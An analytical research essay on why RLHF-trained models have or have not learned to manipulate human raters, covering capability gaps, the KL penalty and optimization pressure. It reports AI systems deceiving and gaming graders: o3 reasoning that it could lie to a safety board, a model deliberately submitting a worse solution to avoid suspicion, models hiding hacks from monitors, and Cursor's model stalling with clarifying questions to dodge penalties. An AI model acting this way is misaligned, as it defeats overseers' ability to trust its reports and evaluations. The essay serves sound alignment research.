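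A paid rater is better placed to catch errors than these participants were. Political opinions have no answer key, and nobody paid the participants to catch errors. A rater has guidelines, can often look things up, and usually sees a competing answer. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues are closer to a rater's task, and in both, some convincing wrong answers fooled people. Together with the persuasion studies, these experiments make it hard to argue that current models cannot write a false but persuasive answer.

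In both of the large persuasion studies, a prompt told the model to persuade. The studies therefore measure the ability to persuade, while the prediction about RLHF is that training would lead a model to use that ability without instruction, to gain reward. The studies come closest to testing this prediction when they select replies by predicted opinion change. For the open models, that selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, even though it targeted only persuasion. But the prompts had already told the models to persuade, and picking the best of several replies does not change the model that writes them.

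### Judging when the falsehood will go unnoticed

Models do consider whether they will be caught. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss, the model first answers a survey privately and then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. At one point o3 reasoned, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie," then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. In another test, it considered whether a monitor would see that it had run code during its private reasoning.

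*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes two cases. In the first, Anthropic found that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

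Both models cheated and were caught. A high rate of detected cheating suggests that models predict detection poorly or do little to avoid it, though evaluators cannot count the cases they missed. In Steinhardt's example, deception was worthwhile only if it went undetected at least about 91 percent of the time. None of these cases shows that a model can reach that rate against careful raters, or predict when it will.

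### A threshold or a gap

"Too weak" can mean two things. It may mean that a model has not reached some fixed level of ability, or that it is not far enough ahead of the people checking it. Let m be the model's skill at making wrong answers convincing and r the rater's skill at catching them. If there is an absolute threshold T, manipulation becomes possible when

m > T,

whoever the rater is. If what matters is the gap between model and rater, it becomes possible when

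m − r > g,

where g is the lead needed for a false answer to earn more than an honest one.

The evidence on misleading answers suggests that manipulation depends on the gap between a model's ability and its raters' ability. Even the small models in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues misled hurried evaluators, but the same answers might fail against an expert with a full test set. A model can therefore be able to mislead raters on one task but not another, and better tools for raters can remove that ability. Cotra expected such improvements to reach a limit. In her example of the medieval Church, even the brightest scholars of the age would share errors that a model could cater to.

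The ability to detect that someone is rating the answer has something closer to a fixed threshold, because it depends mainly on the model's situational awareness, while the other three abilities depend on who the rater is.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt found early evidence that exploitation grows with capability. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, varying factors such as agent size and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level. The rewards were fixed formulas, with no rater who could improve, so the experiment cannot show whether exploitation depends on an agent's absolute capability or on its lead over the rater. It does show that a weak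 agent's good behavior can be a poor guide to how a stronger agent will behave.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They describe an escalation from exploiting surface features such as length, to fabricating reasoning, to exploiting the evaluator's biases, and finally to tampering with tests or tools. They order results from many separate studies in this way. Settling the question for RLHF would require training models of several sizes on the same human ratings and counting how many wrong answers the raters accept from each. The persuasion studies compared models on similar audiences, but none of those models was learning from ratings.

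### Whether the abilities work together in training

Weakness is a good explanation of why nobody saw deliberate manipulation from the chat models of 2022 and 2023. It is less convincing for the models of 2025 and 2026, which often recognize tests, out-persuade expert humans on request, and consider whether they will get caught. If these abilities were sufficient for manipulation, someone should by now have seen models use them on raters, at least on tasks where checks are good. Nobody has, so weakness cannot be the whole explanation.

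Defenders of the view can reply that the abilities must work together, unprompted, during training. Suppose that an attempt at manipulation fails if the model misjudges the rater's errors, writes an unconvincing answer or misjudges the chance of detection, and that these failures are independent. The model would have to avoid each failure about 97 percent of the time to reach Steinhardt's 91 percent. Abilities that look impressive separately could still be too unreliable together for manipulation to be worthwhile.

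The evidence for the two abilities also comes from different settings, since models persuaded people in political conversations but reasoned about graders mostly in coding and agentic tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about its grader only on tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning.

Their own experiment tests part of the reply, by asking whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a grader that rewards one behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks. If R₁ is how often a behavior appears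 when the grader supposedly rewards it, and R₂ how often it appears when the other authority wants it instead, then

R₁ − R₂

is positive when the model sides with the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other is essential. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model trying to help might infer that users shared it.

In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from keeping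 the promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Training thus linked models' knowledge of the grader to their behavior, though it was not designed to. This link can also help a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training.

o3 was already reasoning about graders when its alignment training began, so the timing of its training does not support the reply either. Some of that reasoning, called metagaming, survived. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples between the end of capabilities training and release. On a task about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.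 A LessWrong post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, concludes that models of roughly late 2024 could start gaming their training much more easily than its author had expected.

The reply is still partly plausible because all of these graders were automatic. Breaking a promise when a grader rewards it is a simple choice that doesn't require convincing a skeptical person. No published experiment shows a model, without instruction, noticing a human rater, working out what that rater will miss, and writing a convincing falsehood that exploits it. A lack of ability could still explain the absence of manipulation tailored to one person, since there is the least evidence that models can do this. It is a poor explanation for the absence of falsehoods that would work on most raters, because current models can already write those when asked. If training does not elicit them,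 the more likely reason is what training rewards, how strongly it optimizes for that reward, or whether the model ever samples such an answer.

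## The view that the KL penalty holds models back

Models can write convincing falsehoods on request, but RLHF has not brought this behavior out. One explanation is that the training discourages large changes in behavior. Developers have usually subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, so an answer that the starting model would almost never write must receive a much higher reward than ordinary answers before it becomes common. On this view, the penalty keeps manipulation of raters rare because the starting model seldom attempts it.

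A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy's answers close enough to the starting model's that the reward model's errors stay small.

### What the penalty measures

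Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and a starting model π₀, it is

D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. In words, draw answers from the trained policy, work out how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

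KL divergence increases much more when a policy takes up a rare behavior than when it drops a common one. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it half the time, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. If the starting model gives it half the time and the trained policy never does, the divergence is only about 0.7 nats.

A model can mislead people by leaving things out. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong answers became more convincing partly because the model stopped contradicting itself. If half of a model's wrong answers contain a contradiction that would alert a rater, a policy could replace those answers with consistent wrong ones at a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats, and the penalty does little to prevent a change that small.

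### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x)] − β D_KL(π‖π₀).

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of the policy's answers, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*, so it is highest when the two are the same.

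Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as updating beliefs on evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probability of each answer, exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence, and π* combines the two. A high β makes the evidence weak, so the policy stays close to the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's answers fluent and varied. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want.

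In this interpretation, the "evidence" is whatever the reward model scores highly. If raters reliably prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth, the update favors the falsehood, and the only protection is a low probability that the starting model would produce it.

### A one-in-a-million behavior

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators trained with the same objective, shows that at the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs equals their ratio under the starting model multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Other properties of the outputs, such as whether one of them is deceptive, affect the ratio only through the starting probabilities and the rewards.

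Suppose manipulative answers start with a combined probability of one in a million, all other answers earn the same reward, and each manipulative answer earns D more. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by exp(D/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For the probability to reach 50 percent, the odds must rise about a millionfold, which requires D/β to be about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If the starting probability is 1 percent, D/β only needs to be about 4.6.

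| Starting probability | D/β needed to reach 50 percent | KL divergence at 50 percent | Probability reached if D/β is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.2 nats | 0.015 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.9 nats | 1.5 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 nats | 60 percent |

The last column uses the same penalty and reward advantage for every behavior. After training, the rarest behavior is still negligible, but one that began at 1 percent has become the model's usual answer.

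In Steinhardt's example, a successful deception is rated half a point higher than a good honest answer, so D is at most 0.5. For the one-in-a-million behavior to reach 50 percent, β would have to be below about 0.036 points per nat. For the 1 percent behavior, it would have to be below about 0.11. Any risk of detection reduces D and therefore lowers the required β further.

The penalty therefore suppresses behavior that is rare at the start and earns only slightly more reward, whether or not it is manipulative. This fits the record fairly well. The behaviors that RLHF sometimes amplifies, such as flattery and writing at length, are already common in starting models. Deception tailored to one rater is presumably much rarer in them, and nobody has documented it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, when models were trained on preferences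 without a separate reward model, those with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

This protection depends on the starting model, though. Developers often begin RLHF with a model that has already had other training, and the penalty then preserves habits from that training. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and o3 was already reasoning about its graders when its alignment training began. A model like o3 thinks about its grader far more often than one time in a million, even if it still lies to human raters that rarely.

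A low average divergence is also poor evidence that a model does not manipulate, because manipulation on a few prompts barely changes an average over all of them. If a policy adopted the one-in-a-million behavior half the time on one prompt in a hundred, its average divergence would rise by only 0.06 nats, although the reward advantage on those prompts would still have to be 13.8 times β.

### How much divergence training uses

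The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) make it possible to compare 6.2 nats with what training actually uses. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence from best-of-n sampling is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for a similar amount of optimization. A change of 6.2 nats was thus well within the range of these experiments, although a model may never sample a behavior even if the KL penalty leaves room for it. The models were from the GPT-3 family, so the numbers indicate a rough scale and do not describe current commercial training.

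Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimization, the point at which the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

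With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization against them could go further before it did harm.

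The finding about the penalty itself raises a problem for the view. In reinforcement learning, the penalty let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve its gold score there. It acted much like stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how fast the policy moves away from its own recent versions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping at a chosen divergence is also an implicit form of KL regularization. If the view is right, the limit on how far the policy moves in total is holding models back, and developers can set that limit without an explicit penalty.

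The experiment cannot show whether keeping a policy close to its starting model protects raters. The gold model defined true quality, so a bad answer that it scored highly would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues list this among their main limitations and give the robot hand as an example. They also did not expect their curves to describe a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, because their models were too weak to do this.

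Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the work by asking how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They derived, and then confirmed in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K much above log M adds little and risks overoptimization. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, whose logarithm is 12.6. Their theory reduces that number when comparisons made for one prompt say little about others. If only one comparison in a thousand were relevant, the logarithm would be 5.7. These are orders of magnitude and not recommended settings, but they suggest that a developer could reasonably allow about as much divergence as the one-in-a-million behavior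 needs.

More comparisons bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but they do not correct mistakes that most raters share. A developer who raises K because there is more data may be guarding against the reward model's own errors while giving the policy more room to exploit the raters' shared mistakes.

### Rewards with extreme values

Kwa and colleagues found that the penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. This failure depends on the reward having a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a high value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, it falls at least exponentially.

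A trained policy could behave like the starting model except that, with probability c/t, it gives an answer whose reward is above t. These answers add about c to the average reward however large t is, because they become rarer as t rises but each is worth more. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the divergence they add shrinks toward zero as t rises. The policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high average reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy's answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

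Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed. The best text the search found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

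Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better answers if the reward's errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. They think real errors are not independent of quality, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Catastrophic Goodhart is more of a danger for reward models than for human raters. On a scale from 1 to 7, even the most manipulative answer can't earn more than 7 from a human rater, and this limit rules out the extreme rewards that the proof depends on. A reward model trained on those ratings may still give scores with no upper limit. Manipulation that works on people is more likely to give a modest, reliable advantage, which is the case in the table.

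### Whether closeness means safety

Critics of this view object that nobody has shown what a small KL divergence implies for anything people care about. Internet text contains many threats, bribes and persuasive lies, so a model trained on it may be fairly likely to produce them. A policy that stays close to such a model is therefore not obviously safe. Training on that text could also make it easier for a policy to exploit raters' predictable mistakes.

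Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The starting model imitates people imperfectly. Suppose it gives a small probability to an action that people would never take, because it cannot rule the action out. A policy that matched the model exactly would have zero KL divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it would sometimes take that action.

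Cohen and colleagues also prove that an ideal imitator offers little restraint in new situations. After an unprecedented event, the imitator must give some probability to people behaving differently, especially if a simple rule describes the new behavior. "Maximize the reward from now on" is such a rule, so a policy that follows it after the event can earn almost the highest possible reward while diverging only modestly from the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. The proof concerns a theoretical imitator that assigns probability to every computable hypothesis, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. When they trained a real language model with a KL penalty, it did exploit the probability that the starting model gave to simple behavior, a result they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

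Defenders reply that the case for the penalty rests on experiments, so it does not need a theorem. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize text with penalties of different strengths. As weaker penalties let the models move further from the starting model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Cohen and colleagues themselves accept that an outcome that is very unlikely under the starting model stays very unlikely if the divergence is small enough.

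The reply is convincing about gibberish, which the people judging the summaries could recognize. It does not settle the question about manipulation, because the experiment measured quality by human preferences, so a summary that misled its judges would have counted in favor of the weaker penalty. It would help to know how often a starting model gives manipulative answers to ordinary requests. The amount of manipulation in its training text is a poor substitute, since a model can be trained on many accounts of bribery and still almost never offer a bribe when someone asks for a summary.

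### Recipes without the penalty

Several training recipes from 2025 and 2026 weaken or omit the KL penalty. They provide a rough test of this view, because if the penalty were limiting manipulation, removing it should lead to more.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer in mathematics. One reason is that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. *SPOGW* (2025) gives another reason, citing recent research: models trained to reason at length move far from the starting model anyway.

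The effects varied with the task:

- *APO* (2025) found that models learned reasoning tasks faster without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks.
- In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty made no noticeable difference to training.
- In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. That penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy, so it steadied the training without tying the policy to its starting point.
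- *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained on coding tasks without regularization exploited its grader in 49.8 percent of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model.

The coding result supports part of the view, since a strong enough KL penalty did stop an exploit. But it also shows that such a penalty can limit real improvement, because it penalizes both in the same way. Developers who want large gains therefore have a reason to weaken it.

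Some training methods keep the penalty but update the model it is measured from. *SPOGW*, for instance, discusses measuring divergence from the model saved after the previous round of training. The penalty then limits the speed of change but not the total. If each round reaches its optimum, the odds of a behavior are multiplied by exp(D/β) each time. With D/β at 5, the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior would still be under 3 percent after two rounds but about 77 percent after three.

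Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. They propose replacing the penalty with gradient regularization, which steers training away from places where a small change in the policy changes the reward sharply. In their experiments, this worked better than the KL penalty and prevented a policy from exploiting its judge. If such replacements spread, other methods may still restrain policies trained without a KL penalty.

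The lack of a surge in rater manipulation since these changes is weak evidence against the view, because most of the recipes used automatic checks and so had no human rater to manipulate. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same human ratings with several values of β, then compare the raters' verdicts with known answers. If the view is right, raters should accept more wrong answers from the copies with weaker penalties, even among equally accurate copies. Without that test, the penalty is a plausible explanation for the absence of rare, elaborate manipulation that would earn little extra reward, but it cannot explain the absence of misleading answers that starting models already give fairly often and that raters clearly prefer.

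## The view that training has pushed too weakly

A policy also stays close to its starting model if training ends early. On this view, RLHF has never optimized hard enough to teach models manipulation, with or without a KL penalty. Runs are short, many training episodes consist of a single reply, human ratings are expensive, and developers stop training when they see quality fall.

### Why RLHF runs are short

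The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what raters tend to like, not whether an answer solves the problem. He added that developers can't run RLHF for too long because the policy quickly learns to game the reward model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek encountered this problem when training its reasoning model R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its large-scale training on reasoning to prevent reward hacking. It used them only in a later stage, to make the model more helpful and safer. Even there, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy hacked the helpfulness reward model while the policy's performance on reasoning tasks fell.

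The cost of human ratings limits a training run indirectly. A reward model can score any number of answers without raters reading each one. But once the policy's answers have drifted far from those that raters compared, keeping the scores reliable takes new ratings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models reason at greater length and interactions take more steps.

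Stopping training early may protect raters by accident. If the policy exploits the reward model's own errors first, it starts writing answers that people recognize as bad, and developers end the run before it has had much chance to exploit the raters' errors. Collecting fresh ratings during training would weaken this protection, because they correct the reward model's own errors but not the raters', and so allow a longer run.

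Christiano has written that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behavior compared with other ways of training it. He thought the difference between an OpenAI model with supervised fine-tuning and its RLHF-trained successor was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT would have made a similar impression on the public if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

R1 is a reason not to take this view too far. Its final stage of reinforcement learning combined reasoning problems with rewards for answers that people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, from 62.1 to 87.6. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent.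 Training on preferences can evidently change how a judge rates a model's answers by a large amount, even when the model's mathematical ability barely changes.

Weak training is only partly reassuring, because a run too short to teach a model to manipulate may also be too short to remove any manipulative tendency it already had.

### A behavior must occur before training can reward it

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples. A manipulative answer might earn a very high reward, but this has no effect on training until the model writes one. If each answer is manipulative with probability p, the probability that N answers include at least one manipulative answer is

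1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the behavior initially appears in one in a million answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of including an example. The chance is about 63 percent with a million answers and about 95 percent with three million.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding, with more than 19.3 million sampled answers in total, or about 59,000 per run. A run of that size would have about a 6 percent chance of sampling the one-in-a-million behavior. These were small research runs, and companies seldom publish how many answers they sample in theirs.

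Learning from a single example doesn't make a behavior common. Suppose a behavior initially appears once in a million answers, and learning from each example makes it ten times as likely. After the first example, the model needs about 100,000 more answers to produce the second, then about 10,000 to produce the third. Almost all of the wait comes before the first example, so a model could go a long time without showing a highly rewarded behavior and then learn it quickly.

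Deng and colleagues studied how long reward hacking takes to emerge. They trained two small models on programming problems that contained a loophole. In one version, the model could write the function that tested its own program. In the other, it could see some of the tests and hard-code the expected outputs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploited the loophole.

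Reward hacking could start earlier when the model wrote more attempts per problem, because a rare exploit was then more likely to turn up. But the timing did not depend only on how often a policy hacked before training, since some that had hacked little took it up sooner than others that had hacked more. In the version with visible tests, obvious hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, yet it eventually dominated. Rewarding a hack on one problem could also make hacks more likely on others, so the model doesn't have to find an exploit separately for every prompt.

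The starting probability also depends on the model. A model that reasons about its grader before answering, as o3 did, can think of an exploit and try it. If one in 10,000 answers is manipulative at the start, instead of one in a million, a run of 100,000 answers will almost certainly include some manipulation.

### Small steps toward manipulation

A model can develop a manipulative strategy gradually. Suppose this takes three changes: the model starts flattering people, then states doubtful claims with false confidence, and finally backs them with invented evidence chosen for the particular reader. Suppose also that each change has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring once the previous one has become normal.

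If every change earns slightly more reward than the last, the model needs only about 100 answers to produce the first example of each, plus the training needed to make each change common. If only the complete strategy earns more, all three changes must occur by chance in the same answer, which has a probability of one in a million. A gradual path therefore removes most of the difficulty of finding the strategy, but it doesn't remove the KL penalty, which depends on how far the policy has moved, whatever the route.

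The early steps of the escalation that Wang and colleagues propose are plausible. Raters in the study by Sharma and colleagues slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers once the arguments became consistent. However, Wang and colleagues did not trace the escalation in a single chat model.

Training cannot gradually teach a model to manipulate raters if any step along the way lowers the reward, as a detected deception does in Steinhardt's example. A model that is still bad at inventing evidence would lose reward by trying, so training would discourage the clumsy attempts that might have led to skilled ones. Manipulation can develop gradually only if raters also miss the clumsy attempts, or if the model becomes skilled at deception in some other way.

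Strategies that unfold over several turns are harder for training to find. Suppose a model could gain a rater's trust over three replies and exploit it in the fourth. If each reply independently has a 1 in 100 chance of making the right move, the full strategy appears in one conversation in 100 million. If only the fourth reply increases the reward, training must also determine which earlier replies contributed to it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. A model that can plan has better odds, because its moves are not independent.

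When an episode consists of one reply, even a lucky discovery is impossible, because training never rewards a reply for what it makes possible later. Single replies can be common in training data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of which contain only one exchange, though these are only an indirect guide to the episodes in R1's reinforcement learning.

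### What stronger optimization produced

Developers have since found rewards they can optimize against for much longer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, such as a unit test or a match against a known answer, replaces human judgment. Karpathy's review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes this as the new major stage of training. Karpathy considered RLHF thin and short by comparison, and thought verifiable rewards allowed longer training because models could not game them.

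Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, with rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But models have gamed such rewards. Deng and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models exploited the programs that tested their code. They also cite a study of reward hacking in Anthropic's production training, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which other misbehavior followed the hacking. Baker and colleagues found that penalizing hacking with a monitor during training can lead models to hide it.

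Anthropic said that its released model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code for special cases partly because reinforcement learning had rewarded this, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026).

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in 39 of 128 runs, or 30.4 percent, including all 21 runs of one task. In another task, which called for fast graphics processor code, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

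By June 2026, cheating had made one model's time horizon hard to measure. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model succeeds at half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

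### Whether pressure made the difference

Training with verifiable rewards involved much more optimization than RLHF, and overt reward hacking appeared. This doesn't show that RLHF would have led to similar behavior with as much optimization, because the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

- Difficulty: *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and found that hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. Programming problems often defeat every honest attempt, whereas most chat prompts have an acceptable honest answer.
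- Visibility of the grader: o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that one reason may be that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though harder tasks or different software could also explain the gap. A model can't inspect a human rater in this way.
- Model strength: many of the chat models that failed to manipulate their raters were much weaker than o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

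Difficulty matters partly because of how training assigns credit. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer a credit of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt succeeds by hacking. If all the honest attempts fail, the hack's credit is about 3.9. If seven honest attempts also succeed, its credit is 1, and if 14 do, it is about 0.26. Chat replies are more like the cases in which honest attempts also succeed. If scores for ordinary replies have a standard deviation of one point, a misleading reply that scores half a point above average gets a credit of only about 0.5. RLHF can therefore push more weakly toward an exploit than training on programming problems does, even when both sample the same number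 of answers.

Some experiments vary the amount of training while keeping more of the other factors fixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. They tested each version on eight tasks where a model could score well by doing something unintended. All four models exploited the tasks more often after the training, with increases of 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent on coding tasks and by 43 percent on the others.

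In another task, the model acted as a customer service agent and had to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The model counted as gaming the task if it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones, which raises its ratings without changing anyone's opinion of it. Language models played the customers. The comparison doesn't completely isolate training pressure, because reinforcement learning also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to exploit them.

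Models can also learn to exploit the grading of prose, at least when another model does the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and science questions in which a language model checked answers against lists of criteria. A separate panel of judges checked the same answers. The share of the grader's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

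Researchers could not have detected this from the reward alone, just as they cannot detect manipulation from approval ratings alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the reward can rise while hacks make up a growing share of the accepted answers. Together, these experiments are good evidence that more optimization leads to more exploitation of automatic graders, including graders that read prose.

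### From automatic graders to people

The evidence is much weaker for human raters. A model can exploit a bug in a test every time, but a persuasive falsehood may convince one rater and alert another. METR found that o3 usually hacked in simple ways that were easy to detect, so a competent rater who read the code would have marked it down. METR thought its tasks were more like the environments where models learn to get high scores than like those used for RLHF. But it expected similar behavior in any reinforcement learning where a model benefits from convincing a judge that its answer is good.

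Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has tried something close to prolonged training on human reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens from real use.

Cursor's model learned two ways to hack its reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the reward in both cases.

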